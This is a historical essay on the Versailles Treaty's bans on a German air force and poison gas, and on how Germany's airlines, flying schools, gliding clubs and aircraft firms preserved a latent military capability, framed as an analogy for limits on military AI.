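# Interwar German Civil Aviation and Chemicals as a Hidden Base for Rearmament, and What It Suggests for Limits on AI

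## What did the Treaty of Versailles forbid, and what did it leave Germany?

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919 after losing the First World War, forbade it an air force and poison gas. Germany could still run airlines and flying clubs, build civil aircraft after a delay, and keep the world's leading chemical industry. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In March 1935 his government announced that Germany had an air force again, the Luftwaffe, which went to war over Poland in September 1939. Some of what the Luftwaffe needed had survived the 1920s in civilian form. The rest came from secret military work, foreign partners and heavy public spending, and the proportions are still disputed. The case is relevant today because a limit on military artificial intelligence (AI) that left the commercial industry growing would resemble what the Allies attempted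 in 1919 with aeroplanes and chemicals.

*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) traces the Allies' decision to disarm Germany, which had not been one of their reasons for going to war, to the way the fighting ended. The German army withdrew in good order, the Ruhr industrial district stayed intact and in German hands, and a working General Staff could have rebuilt the forces quickly. The French expected a war of revenge. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, was campaigning on a promise to abolish Britain's conscript army, and that promise would be easier to keep if Germany had no large army. German delegates took no part in drafting the terms. When they objected, the Allies replied that disarming Germany was also among the "first steps" towards a general limitation of arms, according to the notes in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German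 Army (Art. 159 to 163)*.

The military terms are in Part V of the treaty, Articles 159 to 213. They cut the army of the Reichswehr (the German armed forces of 1919 to 1935) to 100,000 volunteers in ten divisions, dissolved the General Staff, and banned tanks and submarines. They did not restrict the military budget. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, had wanted control over German military spending, but the committee that drew up the first full scheme did not take up his proposal. Tanner notes that Germany later used this budgetary freedom to invest heavily in military research.

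### Arms factories and poison gas

Article 168 allowed Germans to make arms, munitions and other war material only in factories whose locations the Allied governments had approved, and it let the Allies limit the number of these factories. All other establishments that made, stored or designed war material had to close within three months. Article 169 required Germany to surrender surplus weapons and any "special plant" for making them. The full wording is in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*.

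These articles do not define "war material", so inspectors had to decide case by case whether goods with both civilian and military uses (now called dual-use goods) counted. Tanner's example is the sporting rifle. A lathe or a nitric acid plant raised the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Article 171 strictly forbade Germany to manufacture or import "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", on the ground that their use was already prohibited. It extended the ban to materials "specially intended" for making, storing or using them. That wording did not cover a chlorine works with ordinary customers, because chlorine, the first gas Germany released on a large scale in the war, was also an everyday input for bleach and dyes. chemworldwars' *Disarmament*, an online history, interprets the gas ban as aimed largely at the size and sophistication of the German chemical industry. If so, the article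 failed in that aim, because it did not limit the industry's size or sophistication.

Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose the nature and method of manufacture of all explosives and toxic substances that it had used in the war or prepared for use. This was a one-time disclosure, and the article did not require Germany to report what its chemists discovered afterwards. The bans in Articles 168 and 171, by contrast, had no end date.

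### The air clauses

Article 198 reads: "The armed forces of Germany must not include any military or naval air forces." This ban was also permanent. The only exception allowed Germany to use up to a hundred unarmed seaplanes to search for mines until 1 October 1919. Article 199 gave Germany two months to demobilise its airmen, except for a cadre of 1,000 who could stay until the same date. Article 200 let Allied aircraft fly and land freely in Germany until Allied troops had left.

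Article 202 required Germany to hand over all military and naval air material within three months, including aeroplanes, airships, engines, guns, bomb-dropping gear and photographic equipment. Article 201 banned the manufacture and import of aircraft, aircraft engines and parts of either in Germany, for civil as well as military use, for six months after the treaty came into force. The US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* prints these articles with notes on how the Allies applied them.

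The treaty permanently banned a German air force, while its ban on the aircraft industry was to last six months. Civil flying was lawful, and Articles 313 to 320, in a separate part of the treaty, presuppose it. They let Allied aircraft use Germany's public aerodromes on equal terms and required German aircraft to follow the international rules on lights and signals. Vocke (1981), in *Zivilluftfahrt unter dem Versailler Vertrag*, also infers that the treaty allowed civil flying. The obligations in Articles 313 to 320 lapsed on 1 January 1923.

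Germany lost nearly all its wartime aircraft after the armistice of November 1918 by every count here, though the totals differ. ADL, a German society for aviation history, counts 21,386 aircraft in Germany at the armistice, of which Germany gave up or destroyed 14,001 under the treaty. After armistice deliveries and other losses, about 1,275 old military machines were left as candidates for civil use. A German chancellor's speech of March 1935 put the handover at 15,714 fighters and bombers, and a newspaper count that Tanner cites gave 13,383 aircraft destroyed by spring 1922. In May 1922 the British air minister told Parliament that Germany had 225 machines available for civil air transport, 100 of them ex-military and reportedly in bad condition (Hansard, 1922).

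### The ban on building aircraft

The treaty came into force on 10 January 1920, so the building ban should have ended on 10 July. The Allies decided at a conference in Boulogne to extend the ban because Germany had not finished handing over its military aircraft. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke 1981) reports that in January 1921 the Allies sent Berlin six demands on aviation, including acceptance of the longer ban and of any definitions they chose for telling civil from military aircraft. Germany refused, arguing that the treaty gave no basis for the demands. The Allies occupied three towns in the Rhineland and then, in the London ultimatum of 5 May 1921, threatened to occupy the whole Ruhr. Germany gave in within a week.

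A German law of 29 June 1921 prohibited the building and import of aircraft for an indefinite period. A decree of 9 July seized every aircraft that firms had built since January 1920. By February 1922 inspectors had listed 190 machines that manufacturers had completed or begun despite the ban. Under a compromise, the Allies were to receive a quarter of them, and the rest would go back into use once the ban ended.

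The ban was meant to last six months but lasted almost twenty-eight. It ended on 5 May 1922, three months after the Allies accepted that Germany had met its obligations under Article 202. During the ban's last year, the aircraft maker Junkers produced motorboats, suitcases and cutlery from duralumin, the light alloy it used for aeroplanes, and its competitor Albatros made furniture. According to Vocke, the firms did this to keep a core of skilled staff together.

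### The Nine Rules

Once German factories were allowed to build civil aircraft, the Allies had to define what counted as one. Their Nine Rules separated civil from military aircraft by performance, such as speed and ceiling, which can be measured, unlike an owner's intentions.

An aircraft that went beyond the limits below counted as military, and Germans could not build it. Most of the limits come from Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a July 1922 newspaper report on a statement by Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air. The engine limit and the ban on armour come from *Wonders of World Aviation*, a 1930s magazine.

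| Feature | Limit in the 1922 rules |
|---|---|
| Engine power | 60 horsepower for a single-seater |
| Speed | 170 km/h, apparently measured at an altitude of 2,000 metres |
| Ceiling | 4,000 metres |
| Load | 600 kg |
| Fuel | A prescribed maximum |
| Equipment | No armour, no military fittings, no pilotless flight |
| Airships | 30,000 cubic metres if rigid, 25,000 if semi-rigid, 20,000 if non-rigid |

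Rules 8 and 9 required Germany to declare every aviation factory and register every aircraft, pilot and student pilot. They also limited firms' stocks of spare engines and parts to what civil flying needed.

The Allies applied the rules to some purely civilian aircraft. The engineer Adolf Rohrbach had designed a four-engined, all-metal airliner at the Zeppelin works in Staaken, near Berlin, which could carry 12 to 18 passengers. It flew at over 200 km/h, almost as fast as the best fighters of 1920, and the Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. They also applied the rules to aircraft they had already released for civil use, including six that belonged to a land-survey office. In a 1922 report preserved by Papers Past, a spokesman for the German manufacturers protested that no sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft yet existed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but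 he was right about the engineering, since a fast aeroplane that could carry a heavy load a long way would make both a good airliner and a passable bomber.

Fixed limits also become outdated as technology improves. On 15 March 1924 Germany asked for changes to the limits because aircraft had improved since 1922. Allied experts heard from German experts and agreed unanimously that some changes were due. The Allies notified Berlin of new rules on 24 June 1925. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the most important changes included a higher speed limit at 2,000 metres (Hansard, *German aviation restrictions*). Meanwhile, German designers had learned to work around the limits at home and to build aircraft abroad that exceeded them.

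The revised rules lasted about a year. On 22 May 1926 Germany signed an agreement in Paris with Belgium, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, which the League of Nations' *Treaty Series* lists as a measure for applying Article 198. It took effect on 9 August. Germany confirmed that it would have no military or naval air force, and in return the Allies abolished the performance limits. Restrictions on people and a duty to keep records remained. For six years from 1 January 1926, no more than 36 members of the army and navy could hold pilot's licences. Fifty police officers could also hold them, but the police could own no aircraft. Germany also had to keep full lists of factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations for the League. After August 1926, a German firm could therefore lawfully build civil aeroplanes of any speed and size, and a German airline could employ any number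 of civilian pilots.

### The control commissions

Three inter-Allied control commissions, for land, naval and air matters, supervised compliance from inside Germany. Under Article 205 they could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. The air commission could inspect aircraft and engine factories, visit every aerodrome and hangar, and demand lists of personnel, equipment and firms. The German government paid the commissions' costs and had to supply the labour for the destruction work, as the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* sets out. By Tanner's count, about 400 Allied officers carried out the inspections, supported by another 1,000 staff, and the military commission made 33,381 inspection visits.

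Article 203, however, limited the commissions to supervising clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed". They were to see that Germany handed over its bombers and closed its arsenals, and then leave. There were no permanent inspectors for the permanent bans on gas and on an air force. Instead, Article 213 allowed the Council of the League of Nations to investigate Germany by majority vote. The French had opposed any time limit on control and accepted this as a compromise. The US State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* records that the Council never investigated Germany. From September 1926, Germany itself sat on the Council.

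The commissions left one by one. The air commission ended in March 1922 according to the US State Department, or on 5 May according to Vocke. A smaller body, the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, replaced it. German firms had to send this committee a description of each new design before they started building, and it checked the design against the Nine Rules. The committee stopped work on 9 August 1926, when the Paris agreement took effect, though the State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* dates its formal dissolution to 1 September. The naval commission had left on 30 September 1924.

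The military commission, which also covered arms factories and gas, stayed until 31 January 1927, but it did not work steadily. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, German passive resistance suspended inspections for almost two years. Also in 1923, the Allies changed the commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto, and Tanner writes that its activity slowed considerably.

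### Latent capability and conversion time

The treaty's drafters knew that industry mattered to war. The first part of the treaty is the League's Covenant, and Article 8, reprinted in Coordinamento Adriatico's *1919*, commits League members to exchange information on industries "adaptable to war-like purposes". Such industries are part of a state's latent capability, which means the civilian people, plants, designs and knowledge that it could turn into military force. Conversion time is the time between a decision to rearm and having forces that can fight.

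If a country has an airline with fifty large transport aircraft, its latent capability includes the aircraft, the crews who can find a city at night, the mechanics, and the factory that builds replacements. A workshop might fit the first aircraft with bomb racks in a week, which would give the state a weapon but not yet a bomber force. It would still need bombs, sights, men who have practised aiming, spare parts at military airfields, and officers who know what to attack and why. If all that takes eighteen months, the conversion time is eighteen months, and a neighbour learns very little from knowing that the racks take a week.

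Contemporaries often failed to separate how many aircraft Germany could build from how quickly it could turn them into an air force. Eynac, the French air under-secretary, believed in 1922 that Germany could soon build a fleet of 5,000 to 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. That was a guess about factory output, made when the country had 225 machines fit to be counted, and it left open who would fly such a fleet and how long it would take to convert. The Nine Rules can be read as an attempt to address both questions. They kept civil aircraft so slow and weak that converting them would hardly be worth the trouble, and the lists of factories and pilots would show the Allies how much there was to convert. The Paris agreement removed the performance limits but kept a version of the lists.

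### Timeline, 1919 to 1939

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1919 | Germany signs the Treaty of Versailles |
| 10 January 1920 | The treaty comes into force; the six-month ban on building aircraft begins |
| 29 June 1921 | A German law, passed under Allied threat, prolongs the building ban indefinitely |
| 5 May 1922 | The building ban ends; the Nine Rules now define which aircraft are civil |
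| 30 September 1924 | The naval control commission dissolves |
| June 1925 | The Allies relax the Nine Rules |
| 1925 | The main German dye makers merge to form the chemical company IG Farben |
| 1926 | Luft Hansa, the subsidised national airline, begins operations |
| 9 August 1926 | The Paris air agreement takes effect and the performance limits end |
| 8 September 1926 | Germany joins the League of Nations |
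| 31 January 1927 | The military control commission leaves |
| 2 February 1932 | The League's disarmament conference opens |
| 30 January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor |
| 14 October 1933 | Germany quits the disarmament conference |
| 9 March 1935 | Germany announces that it has had an air force since 1 March |
| 16 March 1935 | Germany brings back conscription |
| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the demilitarised Rhineland |
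| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |

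## How did airlines, flying schools and gliding clubs keep Germany supplied with airmen?

The Paris agreement of 1926 capped the number of military pilots but not of civilian ones. Germany could therefore draw airmen from its national airline, flying schools and gliding clubs, which differed greatly in military value and in how much the army controlled them. The sport-flying schools of 1924 to 1926 were a military scheme under a civilian name. Luft Hansa was a working airline, although its founders had rearmament in mind when they arranged its funding. Gliding was mainly a sport until 1933, and it gave the Luftwaffe far fewer fully trained pilots than its reputation suggests.

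### Luft Hansa and its subsidy

In January 1926 the German government merged the country's two largest airlines, Deutscher Aero Lloyd and the airline of the aircraft maker Junkers, into Deutsche Luft Hansa, which had an effective monopoly. The merger was partly meant to save money. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the state had been paying up to 70 per cent of the costs of earlier airlines, which often flew with a single passenger. The commission puts Luft Hansa's subsidy at 18 million marks a year, which it calls modest.

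The airline's first scheduled flight left Berlin for Zürich on 6 April 1926. The company started with 162 aircraft, most of them outdated, and 1,527 staff. In its first year it flew just over six million kilometres and carried 56,268 passengers and 560 tons of freight and mail. The subsidy came to nearly three marks per kilometre flown, or about 320 marks per passenger, ignoring freight. At the time, a German flying school charged 5,000 marks for a basic pilot's licence, so the same money would have paid for 3,600 licences a year. If the government had only wanted as many pilots as possible, an airline would have been an expensive way to get them.

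The historian Lutz Budrass, who has written books on the German aircraft industry and Luft Hansa, argues in the newspaper junge Welt (2026) that the government moved money intended for illegal air rearmament into civil air transport. He says the aim was to show the Allies that Germany was sincere, so that they might agree to negotiate about the ban on an air force. Ernst Brandenburg, the head of aviation at the transport ministry, devised the policy. The Reichswehr grudgingly gave up the money after Brandenburg persuaded it in private that Luft Hansa's orders would still serve rearmament, because aircraft firms would get practice in series production without making weapons.

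Budrass's article is a polemic against a new company history, which he accuses of hiding the state's role. Deutschlandmuseum's *Foundation of the Luft Hansa* takes the milder view that the airline began as "a purely civilian outfit" and that the Third Reich later used it to train and equip an air force. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Luft Hansa did run a real scheduled passenger service, and Budrass claims only that officials and officers expected the subsidy to bring a military benefit, not that the airline trained bomber crews in the 1920s. The benefit they discussed was mainly practice for factories, and pilots were secondary.

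### What airline work taught

Luft Hansa's crews learned skills that a bomber force would need. The company was one of the first airlines to fly at night, starting with three-engined Junkers G 24s on the route from Berlin to Königsberg in East Prussia. It soon flew non-stop to Moscow and, with stops, 2,100 kilometres to Madrid. In 1934 it opened a mail service to South America, the first regular airline service across an ocean, using catapult-launched flying boats for the Atlantic leg. A newer flying boat, the Dornier Do 18, joined the route in 1936 and let crews cross on instruments when they could see neither sea nor horizon.

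A service like this also needs ground staff to work out how much extra fuel a headwind will require, collect weather reports, choose alternative landing places and keep the engines reliable enough for a timetable. An air force needs the same work done every day, and a country without military aircraft has few other places to learn it. After 1933 Lufthansa's workshops trained technicians for the new air force as well as for the airline.

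However, the 1,527 staff of 1926 included mechanics and clerks, so the pilots among them could have filled only a small part of an air force. A Luft Hansa captain also flew a heavy aircraft along a familiar route to a lit airfield where he was expected, while a bomber crew had to keep formation, find a darkened target under fire, and aim. Airline flying taught perhaps the first half of what a bomber pilot needed to know, and taught it very well, so these men were most valuable as instructors and as leaders of the first units.

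Budrass reports in junge Welt that by 1932, as the disarmament talks in Geneva dragged on, the Reichswehr's leaders were fed up with "their" money keeping an airline going. By early 1933 officials had signed papers to militarise Luft Hansa openly, which suggests that it was not already an air force in disguise. In Budrass's account, Hitler's appointment as chancellor stopped this plan, because he needed a civilian cover for rearmament more than ever.

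### Erhard Milch

Erhard Milch, a member of Luft Hansa's board from 1926, did more than any other director to connect the airline with the Nazis. The airline's subsidy depended on votes in parliament, and from the spring of 1929 the approaching economic crisis put those votes in doubt. Budrass calls Luft Hansa the largest recipient of subsidies in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, which is hard to reconcile with the American description of the sum as modest.

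Budrass writes in junge Welt that the airline fought the cuts by threatening, more or less openly, to change sides. Milch regularly took Hermann Göring, a former fighter pilot and leading Nazi, to the best restaurant in Berlin. The company lent Hitler an aircraft, and Milch and a fellow director met him at Tempelhof airport when he landed. Hitler flew free of charge in the 1932 presidential campaign and could speak in more towns than rivals who travelled by train. The company history that Budrass criticises attributes such contacts to the failings of individual managers, but he regards them as the strategy of a firm that depended on public money. His reading better explains why Milch made so little effort to hide them.

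The broadcaster DW quotes Budrass as saying that the Nazis "saved Lufthansa", which was struggling to survive by the early 1930s. In 1933 Göring appointed Milch state secretary in what became the Reich Air Ministry. Milch stayed on the airline's boards until 1945, so he helped run both Lufthansa and the new air force. He brought the ministry seven years' experience of ordering aircraft in quantity, keeping them serviceable and managing a network of airfields, which few officers in an army without aircraft could have acquired.

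It is harder to say how early Milch was working for the Nazis. In 1941 Emil Georg von Stauß, the long-serving chairman of Lufthansa's supervisory board, boasted on film that, according to Milch, the Third Reich had already been effective at the airline in 1926. Both men stood to gain from such a story by 1941, so it is weak evidence about 1926.

From 1933 onwards, the civilian appearance was deliberate cover. Robert Knauss, who sat on Lufthansa's board in 1934 and 1935, also commanded a wing of the still secret air force. The wing, which had no equivalent in 1926, grouped the airline's aircraft as auxiliary bombers, which were transports fitted to carry bombs until purpose-built bombers arrived.

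### The sport-flying companies

The Reichswehr's own training scheme had a different cover, promoting sport. Frost (2023) reconstructs it in detail in *Die Sportflug GmbH*. By the early 1920s Germany still had many wartime pilots, but they were getting out of practice and no younger men were replacing them. During the Ruhr crisis of 1923 the government paid a few private schools to let a small group of military pilots fly old wartime trainers. This stopgap produced no new pilots.

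In June 1924 the defence and transport ministries secretly helped found Sportflug GmbH, a non-profit company whose stated purpose was to promote German sport flying. Its five shareholders, who together put up 5,000 gold marks, were trustees for the state. The company's papers listed its managing director, Hermann Fricke, as a merchant, but he had been a wartime reconnaissance airman and held Germany's highest decoration. The managing director of a sister company in Bavaria was listed as a painter, but he had been a captain in the Bavarian air service.

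To receive its subsidy, Sportflug had to run seven flying schools and a practice school, train at least 150 new pilots by March 1925 and let another 150 qualified pilots practise free. Each school was a separate local company, which brought in money from towns and local businesses. The founders also hoped foreigners would notice a scattered organisation less than a central one. At Magdeburg, Sportflug bought a failing air-transport firm and kept its name as camouflage. Four more schools in Bavaria brought the total to eleven.

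A quota of places went to young Reichswehr officers and officer cadets. Flying clubs and student groups proposed the remaining pupils, who were civilians aged 18 to 24, nearly all with a good secondary education. By June 1925, military counter-intelligence was checking the backgrounds of some applicants. The full fee was 5,000 marks for a land pilot and 7,500 for a seaplane pilot, but hardly anyone paid it. At Würzburg, only four pupils had paid the full fee by the end of October 1925.

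Unlike ordinary flying clubs, these schools had every civilian pupil sign an agreement, and they kept the only copy. The form used at Würzburg in 1925 in effect enrolled the pupil in a secret military reserve. He promised to keep flying after he qualified, to attend several weeks of practice each year on aircraft that the company would choose, to answer any call to flying duty at any time and without reservation, and to tell nobody.

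The army also got around its men's military status by having some of them train or work in aviation as civilians. Some cadets learned to fly at the defence ministry's expense before they formally enlisted. Heinrich Nopitsch, a serving captain who ran the Würzburg school in his spare time, resigned from the army in 1925 to run it full-time. The ministry assured him that he could return within two years, but he died in a crash that August.

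### How many pilots, and how good?

Frost estimates that the Sportflug schools trained about 380 pupils to the basic A licence between October 1924 and the end of 1926. He has names for 328 of them. At least 44 belonged to the Reichswehr and 10 to the police. The military figure was probably higher, because some soldiers appear in the lists under civilian occupations. At least 148 wartime pilots also took a refresher course and gained a civil licence. The Reichswehr's secret fighter school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union trained only about 120 fighter pilots between 1925 and 1933, though to a far higher standard.

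Most of the 328 names survive because Germany had to send the Allied air committee a list of pupils every quarter. The Allies therefore knew roughly how many people were learning to fly, but Germany hid who was paying, what the pupils had signed, and which of them were soldiers.

A beginner's course usually took four to five months. The pupil made at least 30 flights with an instructor and 30 alone. He then had to pass a theory examination, make several landings on a marked spot, stay above 2,000 metres for an hour, and fly 300 kilometres across country with two landings on the way. The licence allowed him to fly aircraft of up to 1,200 kilograms and 150 kilometres an hour, but not for hire. The first trainers were mostly wartime types. A few were built from airframes that Germans had moved to neutral countries in 1919 and 1920 to save them from destruction, and that the Bavarian company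 bought back cheaply in Holland.

Frost concludes that these pupils gave Germany a small stock of pilots who would have needed "only" (his quotation marks) the military part of their training. Walter Rutschow, who joined the first course at Stettin in October 1924, described what became of his classmates. Several were serving officers who went on to train in the Soviet Union, and some of the civilians later volunteered to follow them. Most regarded the free flying as a hobby and went back to their jobs or studies once they had the licence. A few became airline pilots, including Rutschow, whom Luft Hansa hired in 1927.

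So a scheme with a military purpose also supplied the civil airline, and many of its graduates joined neither the airline nor the military. Its military value depended less on the total of 380 than on a few individuals. Hans Seidemann, for example, later commanded an air corps, and other graduates led bomber and fighter wings. Frost adds that other European states had long trained pilots at a few schools that they ran or subsidised. An outsider who saw only the aircraft and the budget would have found little unique to Germany.

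### The German Air Transport School

The Paris agreement of 1926, aimed partly at this scheme, prohibited all public support, direct or indirect, for sport flying. No more than six soldiers or sailors a year could learn to fly, and they had to do so at their own expense and without special leave. But the agreement let the state subsidise the training of commercial pilots.

The German Air Transport School (Deutsche Verkehrsfliegerschule, or DVS) opened at Staaken, near Berlin, in 1925. It was the only place in Germany where a pilot could earn the full B and C licences, which commercial flying required. The B licence covered aircraft of up to 2,500 kilograms, and the C licence covered heavier ones.

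The Allies obtained the closure of Sportflug, a subsidised sport-flying company. In July 1926 the transport ministry told Sportflug that its subsidy was over. The company began to wind itself up in December and gave its remaining assets to the DVS, a subsidised school for airline pilots. On 1 January 1927 the DVS opened branches at Stettin, Warnemünde and Schleißheim on the airfields of former Sportflug schools, with their equipment and many of their staff. Three other schools survived on private donations under a new company linked to the national association of flying clubs.

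The continuity of personnel from Sportflug to the DVS suggests that the military purpose continued too. Friedrich Wilhelm von Willisen, a close confidant of the army commander Hans von Seeckt, had been a Sportflug shareholder and later chaired the DVS's board of trustees. Carl Bolle, a fighter pilot with 36 wartime victories, moved from Sportflug's head office to the DVS's management and then, in 1933, to Milch's staff at the air ministry. The Schleißheim branch concentrated on aerobatics, which fighter pilots need far more often than airline pilots do. Its head, Martin Zander, had run a fighter school during the war.

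The DVS did train airline pilots. Siegfried von Wittenau began training on seaplanes at Warnemünde in August 1926, stayed when the DVS took over the school, and later flew four-engined mail seaplanes across the Atlantic for Lufthansa. Future airline and air force pilots did much the same exercises, which made the DVS better cover than Sportflug had been. It also brought pupils closer to being able to fly bombers than any other civilian channel did. After the Lipetsk school closed in the autumn of 1933, Germany used the DVS name to hide a much larger military training organisation at home.

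### Gliding before 1933

The Treaty of Versailles did not forbid Germans to fly with engines, though accounts of German gliding often start from that claim. The ban on building aircraft, which lasted until May 1922, did make powered aeroplanes scarce, but lack of money was a more lasting obstacle. In a confidential report of February 1926, which Frost reprints in part, Brandenburg wrote that the number of people able to pay for their own training had fallen almost to zero. A glider needed no fuel, and a club could build one itself.

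The first gliding contest took place in 1920 on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in the Rhön hills of central Germany. Many of the gliders were little better than kites, and many flights ended in a crash. A team from Aachen under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán launched its glider with an elastic rope and regularly kept it up for more than a minute. The contest became an annual event. *Eyes Turned Skyward* (Haylon, 2018) describes gliding as a middle-class pursuit that promised technical progress and soothed the pride of a defeated country. This appeal largely explains why thousands of people with no military plans took it up.

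Officers took an interest from the start. Captain Kurt Student, who oversaw aviation technology in the army's weapons inspectorate, competed in 1920 and returned the next year with his adjutant, who earned glider licence number 18. General von Seeckt came to watch. Hans Jeschonnek, a future chief of the Luftwaffe's general staff, also trained there. According to Frost, the Reichswehr supported the contests between 1920 and 1922 to encourage young airmen. The army had treated gliding as a substitute for powered flight, and its attention shifted to powered sport flying once Germans could build aircraft again and, from January 1923, Germany controlled its own airspace.

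In 1924 Oskar Ursinus, the leading organiser of the Rhön contests, persuaded Brandenburg to support a national society, the Rhön-Rossitten Society. It brought the Wasserkuppe enthusiasts together with a group that flew from the sand dunes at Rossitten in East Prussia, and it ran contests, two schools and a workshop. Its researchers studied how gliders could climb on rising warm air and on wind deflected upwards by a slope, and they developed ways to launch gliders by winch and by aircraft tow. Alexander Lippisch, who led the technical branch from 1925, designed increasingly advanced gliders.

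Kármán later called the Allies short-sighted because he thought their restrictions encouraged the progress they were meant to stop. A glider has no engine to overcome drag, so its designer has to reduce it, and the best way is a long, narrow wing, which engineers describe as having a high aspect ratio. Kármán said Germans learned from gliders the value of such wings, how to distribute weight in a light structure, and where to expect hidden turbulence. He was praising work he had taken part in, but all of this knowledge applied equally to powered aircraft. Before 1933, gliding probably did more for German aircraft design than for the supply of military pilots.

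### What a glider pilot still had to learn

Glider certificates left out much of the training a powered pilot needed, contrary to the popular claim that gliding clubs secretly trained the Luftwaffe's pilots. The table compares the glider tests of the Nazi flying organisation in the late 1930s, described in Taylor's *Fledglings of the Third Reich*, with the powered licences of the mid-1920s in Frost's study.

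| Certificate | What the pupil had to do |
|---|---|
| Glider A | Fly alone for 30 seconds, without manoeuvres |
| Glider B | Fly alone for 60 seconds, with an S-shaped turn |
| Glider C | Fly alone for five minutes without losing height, then pass an oral examination |
| Powered A | Make at least 30 flights with an instructor and 30 alone, then pass the height, landing and 300-kilometre tests |
| Powered B, provisional | Hold the A licence, then make 30 more solo flights and three accurate landings in aircraft of up to 2,500 kg |

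A pupil could hold all three glider certificates after very little time in the air. He would know how to take off, steer and land, and might have a good feel for wind, but he would not know how to manage an engine or navigate across 300 kilometres of country, and he would never have handled a heavy aircraft. Once he had learned these skills, he would still need military training in formation flying, gunnery or bombing, and air combat. When Sportflug reorganised its schools in late 1925, it allowed up to a year for a beginner's powered training, which included aerobatics for gifted pupils but no weapons training.

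Gliding could make the first stage of training shorter and cheaper. Nopitsch reported in April 1925 that it was a very valuable preparation for powered flying. Pupils learned the controls without using fuel or breaking expensive aircraft, and instructors could send unsuitable pupils home early. That autumn Sportflug sent ten pupils to the Wasserkuppe for three months before they started on powered aircraft. But gliding experience was never required. In Rutschow's class at Stettin, two engineering students from Darmstadt had flown gliders on the Rhön, and none of the others had sat in an aircraft before.

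### Gliding under the Nazis

On 25 March 1933, less than two months after Hitler took office, the new German Air Sports Association absorbed the country's flying and gliding clubs. Nearly all of its ranks had an equivalent in the future air force, and many members transferred to the Luftwaffe when Germany announced its existence in March 1935. The government broke up the Rhön-Rossitten Society. Part of its flying club went to the Hitler Youth, while Lippisch and the researchers continued in a new state institute for gliding. The historian Peter Fritzsche, whose work Taylor cites, found that a minority of the association's aviators objected to Nazi influence and asked for a non-political branch. Most glider pilots gave way with little resistance.

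In April 1937 Hitler replaced the association with the National Socialist Flyers Corps. The Luftwaffe was public by then, so the corps openly prepared boys and young men for military service. It took most of its recruits from the flying branch of the Hitler Youth, where boys of 14 to 18 built model aircraft and learned to glide. The corps's courses covered navigation, weather, engines and air law in the first year, and gliding and parachute jumping in the second.

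Nobody knows exactly how many members the corps had. The corps, which had reason to exaggerate, claimed many tens of thousands of volunteers in its handbook. Taylor also reports a wartime Allied estimate that up to 8,000 of the 18,000 men serving in the Luftwaffe in September 1939 had trained with the corps. The Luftwaffe had several hundred thousand men by then, so the 18,000 must refer to a smaller group, if the figure is reliable at all. The estimate also counts every kind of "pre-military training", including radio work and mechanics as well as flying.

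The Luftwaffe's own practice is better evidence. The Luftwaffe did not formally recognise the corps's pilot licences, although the two organisations lent each other instructors and examiners. But it valued the corps's licence for airborne radio operators because Luftwaffe staff supervised the tests. Holders of that licence could normally join a signals unit as specialists. Corps membership also improved an applicant's chances of joining the Luftwaffe. Georg Cordts, who served as an anti-aircraft auxiliary in 1943 and 1944, remembered the corps's recruits as "highly motivated, if insufficiently advanced".

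Pilots like the fighter ace Adolf Galland gave gliding its reputation. He joined a club in Gelsenkirchen as a student in 1931, and later wrote that the badge for his first glider test, a flight of about half a minute, meant more to him than the higher ones that followed. The flight helped make him want to be a pilot, but he had to train as one at other schools. Gliding skill on its own was directly useful in war mainly to the troops who landed by glider. Their wartime commander was Kurt Student, the captain who had competed on the Wasserkuppe in 1920.

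## How did aircraft firms keep designing military machines?

An airliner and a bomber need much the same wings, engines and stress calculations, so German designers could practise most of their trade on civil aircraft. The best-known firms, Junkers, Heinkel, Dornier, Rohrbach and the Bavarian Aircraft Works, lived on airline orders, exports, state support and small secret contracts from the army, and some ran out of money. Civil work could not test a bombsight's accuracy or teach pilots to fight in formation, so the Reichswehr went abroad for that, mainly to an airfield at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

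### How the firms stayed in business

Hugo Junkers, an engineer in Dessau, had made water heaters since 1895. A guide to his papers at the Deutsches Museum dates his aircraft company to 1919, its airline department to 1921 and his engine company to 1923. He could therefore sell aircraft to his own airline until it became part of Luft Hansa in 1926. By then he had lost a lot of money on a factory near Moscow. Archivportal-D, a catalogue of German archives, lists government files from 1926 to 1929 on state support for his works, including an aircraft industry memorandum on the "Junkers crisis". The company was in difficulty again in 1931, according to the Science Museum Group's *Junkers-Flugzeugwerk AG*, and his original heating business went to the engineering firm Bosch.

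The other firms relied on foreign customers. Claude Dornier, whose factory was on Lake Constance, sold flying boats to several countries. Ernst Heinkel set up at Warnemünde on the Baltic at the end of 1922 and soon sold aircraft to Sweden and Japan. Adolf Rohrbach, whose four-engined airliner the Allies had scrapped, founded a company that supplied flying boats to Japan and a three-engined airliner, the Roland, to Luft Hansa. The historian Ian Johnson notes in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024) that Germany and Japan cooperated more widely in aviation from the 1920s.

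The Bavarian Aircraft Works in Augsburg, which built Willy Messerschmitt's designs, depended more on Luft Hansa. Luft Hansa cancelled an order for more M 20 airliners after fatal crashes of that model, and the firm went bankrupt in 1931. Manufacturers had no other large airline in Germany to sell to.

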